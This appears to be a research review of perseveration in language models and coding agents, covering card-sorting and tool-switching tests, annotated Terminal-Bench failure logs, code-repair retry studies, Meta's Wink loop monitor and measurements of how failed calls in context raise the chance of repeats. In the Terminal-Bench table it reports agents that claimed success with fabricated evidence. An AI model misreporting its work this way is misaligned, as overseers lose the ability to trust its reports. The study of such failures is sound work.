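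The hard version also came in three forms: without ambiguous cards, with an ambiguous card only at the start of each rule, or with ambiguous cards from the second card onwards. Feedback of "incorrect" on an ambiguous card eliminates several rules at once. Comparing these forms could show whether models track which rules have been eliminated, but Haznitrama and colleagues do not report separate results for each form.

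### Why the results conflict

Written reasoning accounts for the largest known difference in scores. When Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o write out its reasoning instead of giving only an answer, and changed nothing else, it went from 0.3 completed categories to 4.6. De Langis and colleagues excluded reasoning because people taking the tests they adapted have little time to deliberate. The models they tested scored low, but so did much stronger models that gave only answers, so the small size of some of their models is not needed to explain the failure.

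One likely reason is that written reasoning keeps the failed rule in the context next to the feedback, as when a model writes "I will sort by colour" and then reads "incorrect". A model that replies only with option numbers sees a list of digits and verdicts, and must work out again which rule each digit represented. Li and colleagues' prompt repeated the model's choice, its stated reasoning and the result from every earlier round.

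The instructions also differed. Li and colleagues told models and people that the rule changed periodically and that errors meant they should adjust. Only one of the three basic prompts that de Langis and colleagues print warns that the rule may change. Prompt wording can affect scores considerably. When Hao and colleagues removed a sentence saying that the rule would never combine several features, Gemini fell from 4.8 categories to 2.6, although Claude fell only from 5.0 to 4.7. When they asked Claude to act as someone with poor inhibitory control, it completed 1.5 categories and made twice as many perseverative errors.

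Reasoning does not guarantee flexible behaviour, as the results for Qwen3-VL-235B show. But several models almost never returned to an eliminated rule when the task was given as text, so perseveration on such a simple task is not a general property of language models. The results with reasoning are more relevant to coding agents than the answer-only results, because coding agents usually write some reasoning between actions.

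### Reversals with unreliable feedback

*Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier set of tests, included a reversal task with unreliable rewards. In the easier version, one of two options gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the probabilities swap without warning halfway through. One failure is weak evidence of a swap, so a model that changes its choice after every failure will often leave the better option.

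The scoring makes this task a poor measure of perseveration. It takes how often the model recently chose an option as the model's estimate of that option's reward probability, then compares this with the true value. A model that always chose the better option would have an error of 0.2, the difference between 100% and the true probability of 80%. A model that chose it 80% of the time would get a perfect score but earn a reward on only 68% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% for always choosing the better option. A low score can therefore come from sensible persistence as well as from a failure to switch.

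### Interchangeable tools that stop working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, adapted card sorting to an agent's normal working loop. In the main experiment, a user repeatedly asks the agent to find a meeting time and draft an email. The agent has three groups of five tools for finding a time, such as `calendar_lookup` and `slot_window_lookup`. All the tools accept the same input and appear to do the same job, but only one group works at a time. The others return a bare failure message. The agent can call several tools per request, so it can try another group immediately after a failure.

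Call the groups A, B and C. A works for the first 15 requests and B for the next 25. Ye then copies the session and continues it in three branches:

- **Reversal:** A works again and B stops working.
- **Novel shift:** C works for the first time and B stops working.
- **No shift:** B continues to work.

After another 25 requests, the reversal and novel branches each split into three again. Because the branches continue the same saved session, Ye can compare an agent's behavior with and without a change after an identical history. The agent gets no warning of any change. Its full history stays in the context, so it cannot have lost the record of earlier failures.

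The main experiment used four models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and MiMo V2.5, with 16 starting sessions each.

### Target share and set-shifting accuracy

Ye measures how an agent divides its calls among the groups. The target share s for a period is the number of calls to the working group divided by the number of calls to all three groups. Set-shifting accuracy, Φ, is the product of the target shares for all the periods after the first:

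Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ.

Suppose an agent makes 40 calls in the second period, 30 of them to the working group, and 50 calls in the third, 20 of them to the working group. Its target shares are 0.75 and 0.40, and Φ is their product, 0.30. If it had made no calls to the working group in one of these periods, Φ would be 0.

Suppose another agent calls one tool from every group for each request. It always reaches the working group and can complete every request, but its target share is 1/3. Its Φ is 1/9 (about 0.11) after two periods and 1/27 (about 0.04) after three, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Ye therefore compares Φ only between runs with the same number of periods, and reports task completion separately. A request counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working tool, uses the necessary supporting tools and avoids forbidden actions such as sending the email.

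### Committing to one group or calling several

The table gives Φ for the first three branches, with the share of requests completed in the last period in brackets.

| Model | No shift | Reversal | Novel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 (98%) | 0.27 (100%) | 0.14 (87%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.82 (94%) | 0.41 (75%) | 0.38 (66%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64 (80%) | 0.45 (74%) | 0.15 (39%) |
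| MiMo V2.5 | 0.22 (100%) | 0.31 (99%) | 0.06 (60%) |

One of the two patterns Ye describes is "concentration", in which an agent commits to one group of tools and misses the working group after a change. DeepSeek often did this. In one session it chose group A at the start and ignored both later changes. When C became the working group, the agent tried two tools from A, noted "All failed", and took some meeting times from a supporting tool that compares time zones. It then drafted the email and finished. It did the same over the next 25 requests, with different names and dates.

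In "retention", an agent keeps using the working group but calls other groups as well, as GPT-5.5 did. After the novel shift, it called all three groups for 51% of requests and missed the working group for only 13%. Ye also found that it varied which groups it called, using the same set for every request in 9% of periods, compared with 50% for DeepSeek and 66% for both Gemini and MiMo. It completed most requests, but its Φ stayed low because many of its calls went to groups that did not work.

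Ye tested Claude Opus 4.8 in only six runs because of the cost. The model also called several groups after the novel shift, and it missed the working group for 1% of requests. When A returned, 97% of the model's calls went to A.

### Why a low Φ does not prove perseveration

GPT-5.5 had almost the same Φ without a shift (0.28) as after a reversal (0.27). In the no-shift branch, B had already worked for 25 requests and continued to work, yet the model sent only about half of its calls to B. A shift therefore cannot explain the low score in that branch. MiMo scored higher after the reversal than without a shift.

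For DeepSeek, the comparison does point to difficulty with switching. With the same histories, its Φ was 0.82 without a shift but about 0.40 after either a reversal or a novel shift. Differences this large are very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0006 and 0.00006, respectively).

Before calling an error perseverative, Ye also checks that the agent had adopted the previous group, B, by sending it at least 80% of its calls in the last five requests before the change. DeepSeek met this condition in 12 of 16 sessions and Gemini in 10. In those sessions, after C replaced B, DeepSeek missed C for 36% of requests and Gemini for 71%. Nearly all of these misses were returns to B. This is the experiment's clearest evidence of perseveration, and it closely matches the behavior of a card sorter who keeps using the old rule.

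GPT-5.5 and MiMo each met the condition in only two sessions, so most of MiMo's failures have a different explanation. MiMo used a mixture of A and B and often did not try C at all. The novel shift raises a problem similar to learned irrelevance in human tests. C had failed whenever the agent tried it in the first 40 requests, so the agent might avoid C even if it had no tendency to persist with B. After the change, MiMo made 17% of its calls to C, compared with 82% to A in the reversal branch. Because all three groups remain available, the test cannot fully separate avoidance of C from persistence with A or B.

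Task completion also cannot show whether GPT-5.5's additional calls are hedging, as Ye interprets them, or perseveration. An agent could ignore earlier failures, begin every request with a tool that failed on the previous twenty, and still complete its tasks by switching to one that works. It would waste one call per request. The order of calls could distinguish this habit from deliberate checking, but Φ does not take order into account.

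### How agents interpreted the failure message

One of MiMo's sessions shows how a wrong diagnosis can keep an agent using the same set of tools. When C became the working group, the agent's calls to A and B failed. The agent concluded that no morning times were free, so it tried more tools from A and B to look for other openings, then drafted an email saying that nobody was available. Each new call would have been reasonable if the calendar had been full, but the agent never considered that the tools might have stopped working. The billing agent in the earlier example makes the same kind of mistake when it tries several ways of rounding.

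Ye tested whether a clearer message would help by telling the agent that a tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5 called all three groups less often, but Φ hardly changed for either model. It went from 0.06 with the bare message to 0.05 with the clearer one for GPT-5.5, and from 0.36 to 0.34 for DeepSeek. Vague feedback therefore does not fully explain the behavior of these two models. The test was small, with five runs for GPT-5.5 and four for DeepSeek under the clearer message, and it did not include MiMo, whose session contained the misreading. The word "temporarily" may also have encouraged the agents to try the same tool again later.

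A second harness, with four runs per model, produced broadly similar patterns. GPT-5.5 again called several groups, and DeepSeek again tended to stay with its first choice. But DeepSeek missed B for 72% of requests after the first change, although under the original harness it had settled on B in most sessions by the end of that period. The point at which DeepSeek gets stuck may therefore depend on the harness.

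### The effect of descriptions and instructions

How tool descriptions present the relationship between groups of tools strongly affects how many groups an agent uses. For two other kinds of work, server incidents and cloud storage, Ye wrote two sets of descriptions for the same tools. The first described the groups as parts of a single service, all of which the agent needed for complete information. The second described them as competing providers, any of which could do the job. Agents used fewer groups with the second set in 53 of 64 matched pairs. On the storage task, GPT-5.5 used all five groups per request with the first set and an average of 1.15 with the second.

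Calling fewer groups helped only if the agent chose the right one. DeepSeek's Φ on server incidents rose from 0.02 to 0.26. On storage, Gemini went from calling 3.5 groups to 1.2, but mostly chose groups that did not work. Its Φ reached only 0.04. The near-zero values under the first description are weak evidence about flexibility, because an agent that called every group was following the instructions.

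Ye then returned to the scheduling task and told the agent in the prompt to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded, switch to another group as soon as a tool failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn. The table compares 16 sessions without this policy and 8 with it. The last two columns give the share of requests for which the agent missed the working group after a novel shift.

| Model | Φ without policy | Φ with policy | Missed without policy | Missed with policy |
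|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

DeepSeek's improvement is good evidence that an instruction can change switching behaviour. In one session with the policy, the agent tried a tool from B, which failed, then one from A, which also failed, and then one from C, which worked. It then used only C. All of this happened within a single request, so the model could switch quickly but often had not done so under the default prompt.

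GPT-5.5's larger gain in Φ, from 0.14 to 0.86, is harder to interpret and does not mean that the model had perseverated heavily before. The model already reached the working group for 82% of requests after a novel shift, so most of the gain must come from dropping the extra calls, which the policy explicitly discouraged.

The policy had little effect on MiMo and Gemini. Both score lower than GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek on a general capability index, and Ye suggests that more capable models respond better to the prompt. With four models from four developers, the experiment cannot separate the effect of capability from that of other differences in training.

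### Choosing a strategy and inventing one

Card-sorting and tool-switching tests both supply the possible strategies. A card sorter has three or four attributes to choose from, and Ye's agents have a list of tools with descriptions. If two of three groups fail, the third must work. A coding agent usually has no such list. The billing agent can reject rounding in `line_total` and still have no reason to consider the tax rate in a settings file. To change strategy, it must first come up with another explanation, perhaps by reading files or running a new test, and a model that scores perfectly on card sorting could still fail to do this.

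In card-sorting and tool-switching tests, a rule or tool works for a while and then stops, so the agent has to give up something that used to succeed. A coding agent, by contrast, may stick with a first diagnosis that never worked. Past success can't explain that persistence, so it must have another cause, such as the model's training or the text already in its context.

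## Repeated failures in recorded coding sessions

Logs of complete runs show how often coding agents stay with an approach or a diagnosis that never worked. In July 2026, Zhao and colleagues published a large annotated collection of such logs. The runs come from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks in which automated tests check only the final state of the machine. Seven models worked on 89 tasks in three harnesses, and 1,184 of the 1,794 runs failed. Three of the models are closed (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and four have open weights (DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B). All seven date from 2025, so the rates below describe older agents. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then read each failed run in full and decided every label.

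### How a run fails

In each failed run, the annotators marked the mistake that determined the outcome (the decisive error), the point after which no correct repair followed (the loss of recoverability), and the first visible sign that something was wrong.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository managed by git, a program that records versions of files. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing and left the agent in the wrong directory. The agent took the lack of output as a sign of success, which was the decisive error. By step 6 it had settled on building the site there, and the annotators found no later correction. It wrote every page before seeing its first error at step 23, when git reported that the directory was not a repository.

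This agent did not perseverate before step 23, because it had received no negative feedback. Failed runs often continue for several steps after an error before any sign of it appears. Among the failed runs, the median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point where the run could no longer be recovered, and about 16 for the first visible sign of failure. Many steps on a wrong course are therefore weak evidence of perseveration unless the log also shows what feedback the agent received.

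The loss of recoverability is judged in hindsight and means that the agent did not recover, though a better one might have. The agent in the git example could presumably still have moved its files at step 23. The median gap between the decisive error and the loss of recoverability was one step, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

### What agents do after recovery has failed

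Zhao and colleagues treat every step after a run becomes unrecoverable as wasted, and sort the failed runs by what the agent mostly did in those steps.

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up at once | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Kept repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
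| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Runs in which the agent kept repeating the same approach are the clearest cases of perseveration. They make up 15% of failed runs, or about 10% of all runs, and account for 29% of the wasted steps.

Agents that repaired the wrong problem had detected that something was wrong, but some may also have perseverated in their diagnosis, like the billing agent when each new edit still assumes a rounding error. An agent that attributes the failure to rounding, then the currency, then the test itself is also repairing the wrong problem, but it does not perseverate because it changes its diagnosis each time. The category does not separate these two patterns. Zhao and colleagues describe the typical agent in it as applying further repairs instead of reconsidering its diagnosis, which suggests that the first pattern is common. If every run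 in the category perseverated, the share of failed runs dominated by perseveration would rise from 15% to 39%, and their share of wasted steps from 29% to 68%.

Perseveration seldom causes the decisive error. The annotators also classified the causes of these errors, and only 4.1% came from continuing despite evidence against an assumption. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. Ignoring contrary evidence seems to matter more later, when it keeps the agent from correcting the original error.

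The table is also limited to failed runs, so it leaves out any agent that repeated an approach five times and succeeded on the sixth. It therefore cannot show how often repetition leads to failure.

The collection also leaves out runs that timed out or stopped abnormally. An agent in a loop is especially likely to run out of time, so the true share of repetition may be higher. *Pairing Matters* (2026) kept such runs. Of 1,100 failed runs by lightweight coding agents, 386 (35.1%) fell into its largest category, loops without progress or an exhausted budget. That figure is an upper limit on loops, because an agent can exhaust its budget without repeating itself. The reviewers also found the categories hard to apply and agreed on only 784 of the 1,100 runs.

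### Responding to error signals

In the Terminal-Bench collection, agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Visible error signals appeared at similar rates in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). In 92% of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of failed runs. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

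Agents might succeed more often if they paid more attention to errors, but this comparison cannot establish that, because Zhao and colleagues observed the runs and did not change how any agent responded. An easy task may produce a clear error message that is simple to act on, in which case the ease of the task causes both the response and the success. Task difficulty can badly distort such comparisons. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, in which the familiar link between longer runs and failure reversed once the analysis accounted for difficulty.

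The two groups also had unequal opportunities to respond. A successful run stays recoverable throughout, so a response at any step counts. In a failed run, a response counts only if it comes before the run becomes unrecoverable, which had happened by about step 12 in half of the failed runs. The agent in the git example received its first error at step 23, too late for any response to count.

An agent can also respond to a failed test without changing its strategy. *When Requirements Interact* (2026) measured how often agents edited something and tested again after a failed test. The model MiMo-V2.5 did so 77.1% of the time before further training and 86.0% after it. Because any edit counts, the billing agent would score 100% on this measure while repeatedly rounding the same number.

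### The same wrong program ten times

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, an ICML 2026 study, removes some of these uncertainties by using a simpler task. It gave GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 short programming problems in Python and Java. When a program failed, the model received feedback and tried again, up to ten times. The model received only a critique in one condition and the full history of its attempts in the other.

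Of the programs that the models never repaired, about 38% stayed the same for all ten attempts in the critique-only condition, and about 49% did with the full history. Both figures count only exact repeats, the narrowest form of perseveration, and leave out rewordings of a failed solution.

Models fail to recover partly because they lack the ability to solve the problem. A model was 36 times more likely to recover from a failed program if another of its first attempts at the same problem had passed than if all of them had failed. But inability does not explain why a model resubmits the same program, since a model that cannot solve a problem can still try different programs.

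Showing the model a history of what it had already tried did not improve the recovery rate overall, and it lowered the rate by 7.5 percentage points on the hardest set of problems. This may be because models tend to copy text already in their context.

Some exact repeats could also come from the way a retry procedure works. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) used a common procedure in which each prompt contains the problem, the latest program and its error message. The software always picked the most probable next token. If the model returns its program unchanged, the test produces the same error, so the next prompt is also the same and the model returns the same program on every remaining attempt. A similar loop could account for some of the 38% in the critique-only condition. It explains the 49% less well, because a full history grows after every attempt, which changes the prompt.

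In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to find and fix bugs in C++ programs. The models saw only the current code, with no test results or record of earlier edits, and they often added and removed the same changes repeatedly. These cycles were more common when a model made one small edit at a time than when it rewrote the whole file. When sequences began with correct code and Gemini made small edits without random sampling, it broke a correct program in 29% of turns and repaired a broken one in only 6%.

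These models received no negative feedback, so their cycles were not perseveration. The cycles would look much like it in a log, though, and a detector that compares each edit only with the previous one would miss them. They also show a drawback of removing the history altogether, since a model without a record of its edits cannot detect that it is cycling.

### Similar edits by early-2026 models

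In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models: GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-Coder, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model received short Python programs with bugs. If its first repair failed, it got up to five more passes, each with the current code and a failing test. Most of the successful repairs came within the first two passes. After that, the models kept making similar changes in the same places, much like the billing agent.

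Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that the models' own reasoning had become the obstacle and that the remaining problems were not harder. Their results do not support the second claim, because the problems left after two passes are those the model could not fix quickly, which are likely to be harder for it. The similar edits are still evidence of perseveration, but the experiment does not show how many problems a change of approach would have solved.

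In another of their experiments, a second model supplied a confident but wrong diagnosis of the bug at each of five passes, while the context also contained a failing test. The models generally followed the diagnosis, and they were no more likely to depart from it in later passes than in the first. Yet when asked to judge such diagnoses separately, the same models usually recognised them as wrong. An agent may therefore continue in a failed direction because it was told to, rather than because it favours that direction itself, and a reader could not tell which from a log of edits alone.

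### Loops in production at Meta

Developers at work give agents more varied tasks than benchmarks do, and they can step in when an agent gets stuck. In a February 2026 paper on Meta's Wink system, Nanda and colleagues looked for loops in about 42,800 real sessions over five weeks. A language model classified 5.21% of the sessions as containing an infinite loop. A broader category of tool failures, which includes cases where an agent ignores a failed call and does not adjust, covered 14.02%.

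The loop rate is approximate. The researchers required at least 80% of the classifier's detections to be correct, so some flagged sessions may not have contained a loop. The classifier may also have missed some sessions that did. It also counted unproductive reasoning and repeated edits to the same file, which are not always responses to negative feedback.

Newer or larger models did not necessarily loop less. Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 3.59% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2.18%, although Opus followed instructions better. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison was not controlled. If developers gave Opus harder work, that alone could have raised its rate.

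Wink intervenes while the agent is still working, so it has the difficult task of recognising a stuck agent without knowing how the run will end. When Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run and the task's name, the model identified only 18.2% of the cases already past the point of recovery. Adding the task's requirements raised this to 28.8%. Loops may be easier to recognise than most failures because the repetition is visible in the log.

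After Wink detected a problem, its guidance seemed to work well. A language model judged whether the agent stopped the behaviour and made progress in the next 15 steps. For reasoning problems, the category that includes loops, the model counted 94% of sessions with one intervention as recovered, and 74% of sessions with several. The 94% figure overstates the system's success, because an agent that did not respond to the first intervention was likely to receive another and be counted in the second group. The recovery rate across both groups was about 80%. But some agents would have recovered without help, and a recovered agent may still have failed at its task.

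Nanda and colleagues also ran the detector on some sessions without sending guidance, and this control group gives a better estimate of the effect of guidance. The detector flagged misbehaviour in 18.61% of checks in these sessions and 15.14% of checks in sessions with guidance. Guidance therefore reduced misbehaviour of all kinds by about a fifth, far less than the recovery rates suggest. The difference is statistically significant in the paper's test, which treats checks as independent even though several came from the same session.

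In a separate 15-day trial, Meta turned Wink on for half of its traffic. The tool-call failure rate fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, token use fell 5.3%, and engineers intervened 4.2% less often. The trial is better evidence of cause than the contrast between successful and failed runs on Terminal-Bench, because Meta changed what agents were told and compared the results. The trial did not measure loops separately, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from breaking them.

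In a sample of the sessions in which Wink failed, 37% of the agents ignored the correction. These agents had received the results of their own actions and an explicit message telling them to do something else.

### When further attempts pay off

Most retries in these studies followed a real failure, and many worked. Arimbur gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 up to five attempts at short Python problems. Every model improved, by 5 to 17 percentage points on one problem set and by 16 to 30 on another. Between 76% and 95% of the gain came in the first two repair rounds. Errors with an informative message were the easiest to repair. On the first set, the models fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors but only about 45% of failed assertions, where the program runs but gives a wrong answer.

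A model can still succeed after repeated failures. On one problem, Llama 3.1 8B failed with a wrong answer three times in a row and then produced a correct program. A harness that stopped it after two failed repairs would have saved tokens on most other problems but missed this correct program.

Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, allowed up to ten attempts at each of 32 problems that models had often failed. Each prompt included all earlier programs and the feedback on them. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini continued to improve over many attempts, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini often levelled off after one or two. In one set of trials, DeepSeek-R1 solved 68.8% of the problems within ten attempts, after solving none of them in the initial test.

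Feedback accounts for only part of this gain. The researchers had chosen the problems because models failed them, so some would probably have been solved on a second independent try. They also raised the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes outputs more varied.

Jaiswal and colleagues found that higher reasoning settings did not improve repairs, which seems to conflict with the benefit of reasoning here. But most of their models used up the token limit on reasoning before writing any code, so the result is better evidence about the effect of the limit than about whether reasoning helps a model change course.

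Two of the cases that Zhang and Kothari describe show why a count of attempts cannot separate useful persistence from perseveration:

- On a problem about equalising numbers at the lowest cost, o4-mini tried a short list of candidate values and chose the cheapest. Its first program passed 98.3% of the tests. It kept the approach and changed the list of candidates, which brought it to 99.1% and then to 100%.
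- On a problem about paths in a tree, DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the time limit ten times. Each time, the feedback told it to make its algorithm faster. Its first program undid earlier changes one by one by going back along the path. The sixth read them from a saved list but still undid them one by one. Nine of the ten programs passed exactly 99.56% of the tests.

Both models kept their approach after a failure and were close to passing, but o4-mini's results changed with each attempt, while DeepSeek-R1's stayed almost the same. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a system for reducing the cost of coding agents, uses a similar test. Its monitor reads a summary of an agent's last 24 actions. The monitor should count the agent as making progress if the failures are changing or the agent is narrowing the problem, and as stuck if the same kind of edit and failure recurs.

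### Retrying or starting again

A further attempt can succeed because the model used the feedback or because it had another chance. Researchers separate these explanations by comparing repairs with new programs that the model writes without seeing its earlier failure. If repairs do no better, either the feedback helped little or seeing the failed program made the repairs worse.

Arimbur compared repair with writing fresh programs, allowing five attempts for each method. Repair solved more problems for two models, the same number for one, and fewer for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. It used fewer tokens in every case. But Arimbur generated the fresh programs at a temperature of 0.8 and the repairs at a temperature of 0, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, concludes that repair often has a modest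 advantage, and sometimes none, when both methods produce the same number of programs.

*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested ways of recovering from failed robot-control programs. Asking a model to reflect on its failure led to recovery in 56.0% of cases. Writing a fresh program succeeded more often and took fewer tokens and less time. Models that edited the failed program made smaller changes than models that started again. This is consistent with a failed program anchoring the next attempt, but the editing tests changed both the code the model saw and its instructions, so they do not establish the cause.

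Agents can also change direction too often. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how often people and agents did so in seven machine-learning competitions, for example by switching to a different type of model or way of checking results. People changed direction in 25% of steps, Codex in 9%, and MLEvolve, a harness that develops several solutions in parallel, in 58%. Both agents used GPT-5.4-mini, so the harness strongly affected the rate. More switching did not bring better results. In the three steps after a change of direction, people's scores improved more often than they fell, while MLEvolve's gains and losses cancelled out.

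The best human competitors also returned to approaches they had set aside, in 9% of the versions where this was possible. Most of these returns ended with a better score than the earlier version. Codex returned to an earlier approach once in all its runs, and MLEvolve never did. An agent can therefore go wrong by giving up an approach for good as well as by keeping it too long. The feedback in these competitions was a score rather than a failed test, and an agent whose score is rising has good reason to continue, so a low rate of switching is not in itself perseveration.

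### Newer models

Much less evidence is available on models from the second half of 2026. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), an August study of agents that develop games, describes the main failure of several models. GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped once it had dealt with the problems identified in the task, an error closer to giving up early than to perseveration. Claude Opus 5 had no dominant type of failure and usually looked for further problems on its own. These profiles do not include a rate of repeated attempts, so they cannot show whether the newer models perseverate less than the 2025 models on Terminal-Bench or at Meta.

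## How a record of a failed call can raise the chance of repeating it

In the ten-attempt study, models resubmitted identical failed programs more often when they could see their full history. An August 2026 experiment by Gumaan measured a similar effect directly in the probabilities that small models assign to their next action. Keeping a failed call and its error message in the context made these models more likely to repeat the call, although harnesses keep that record so that the model will avoid it.

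### Corrective gain

Gumaan scores one fixed action twice: before the attempt, and after the harness has added the action and its error message to the context. Corrective gain is the first log-probability minus the second:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o)).

Here a is the failed action, o the error message, C the context before the attempt, and ⊕ means appending. G is positive when the record made a repeat less likely and negative when it made one more likely. G is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, or about 2.72, in probability.

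Suppose the billing agent gives its first rounding edit a probability of 0.20 before trying it. If the failed test lowers this to 0.10, G is ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69. If the probability instead rises to 0.40, G is −0.69.

### Separating copying from meaning

The record adds both the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan also scored the action after a neutral message, which acknowledged the call without reporting success or failure. This gives two terms:

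- copying term = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, neutral message)) − log π(a | C);
- meaning term = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, error message)) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, neutral message)).

Adding the terms cancels the neutral condition and leaves the log-probability after the failure minus the log-probability before it, which is −G.

Suppose the edit's probability is 0.10 before the attempt, 0.50 after a neutral message and 0.40 after an error message. The copying term is ln(0.50/0.10) = 1.61 and the meaning term is ln(0.40/0.50) = −0.22. Their sum is 1.39, so G is −1.39. The error message makes the model less likely to repeat the edit, but the text of the failed edit raises that probability by more.

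### Six small models

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. All six worked in a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Three also repaired short Python programs, with real error output from the interpreter.

Gumaan produced each failed action by changing a correct one, for instance by writing `find_contacts` for `find_contact` or by reversing a comparison in a program. Because every model faced these same failures rather than its own, differences between models cannot come from some of them making harder mistakes.

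The table gives the results for tool calls. Repeat probability is the failed call's share of the total probability of four candidates: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. An exact repeat means the model reproduces the entire failed call under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

| Model | G per token | Repeat probability before | Repeat probability after | Exact repeats after |
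|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −1.21 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −0.93 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.94 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.47 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.92 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.71 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |
| Average | −1.03 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 19% |

Before the failure, no model would have written the failed call under greedy decoding. Afterwards the rate rose to 19%, almost entirely because of the three SmolLM2 models. The probability of repeating the call rose more broadly across models, but for Qwen3 and Llama the other three candidates together remained more probable than the failed call.

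Since e^1.03 is about 2.8, the record multiplied the probability of each token by 2.8 on average. This is a ratio of probabilities, not a change in the odds as Gumaan describes it, because it comes from a difference between log-probabilities. A probability of 0.9 cannot rise that much, so tokens that were unlikely before, such as a wrong argument name, must account for much of the increase.

For a whole call, G averaged −17.38 nats, which corresponds to an increase in probability by a factor of about 35 million. Such an increase would raise a call's probability from one in a billion before the attempt to about 3.5%. Exact repeats can therefore remain uncommon even after a very large increase in log-probability.

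The copying term averaged 14.50 nats, or 83% of 17.38. The meaning term averaged 2.84 nats, so the error message made a repeat slightly more likely than the neutral message did. Gumaan suggests that this is because an error message often names the tool and the argument again. The probability of a repeat was nearly the same after a message that the call had succeeded as after a message that it had failed.

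In program repair, G was again about −1 nat per token. The error output pushed the models slightly away from the failed program, but the effect of copying was much larger.

Copying can do harm because it favors the failed call over similar calls. The failed call's log-probability rose by 17.38 nats, while the correct call's rose by only 4.30, even though the two calls usually shared most of their text. In a further check on two models, Gumaan recorded the failure of a different wrong call instead. The original call's log-probability was then 13.71 nats lower than when its own failure was recorded, so most of the effect depends on the exact text in the context.

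### How models copy from context

Attention heads in a language model use information from earlier tokens to help predict the next one. Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier place where the most recent tokens also occurred and raise the probability of the token that followed. Suppose the context contains the failed call `find_contacts(name='Dana Bergmann')`. Once the model has written `find_`, an induction head can match it to the earlier `find_` and raise the probability of `contacts`. The longer match then makes the opening bracket more likely, and so on through the call.

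This ability is useful when a model must reuse a file path or variable name exactly. The matching works the same way whether the copied text was right or wrong.

Each repeat can also make another more likely. Gumaan cites 2022 work by Xu and colleagues showing that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again. Failed calls had the same effect in the two models tested. Compared with one recorded failure, two identical failures raised the log-probability of another repeat by 3.33 nats, and three raised it by 4.03. Quoting the failed call in the error message added 0.71 nats, while making the message shorter or more informative had no clear effect.

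Gumaan did not examine the models' internal components, so induction heads are a plausible but undemonstrated explanation of these results. Code models were known to copy errors before agents became common. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a code model with 2 billion parameters was 7 to 200 times more likely to make a given type of error when the existing code contained an error of that type. This finding is a correlation, and the model received no message that the code was wrong.

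### Four remedies

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own actions in 24 office tasks, using greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. The conditions differed only in how the harness treated failed calls.

| Treatment of failed calls | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
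| Keep both, add "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Describe the failure without the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keep both, ban the failed string | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Delete the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

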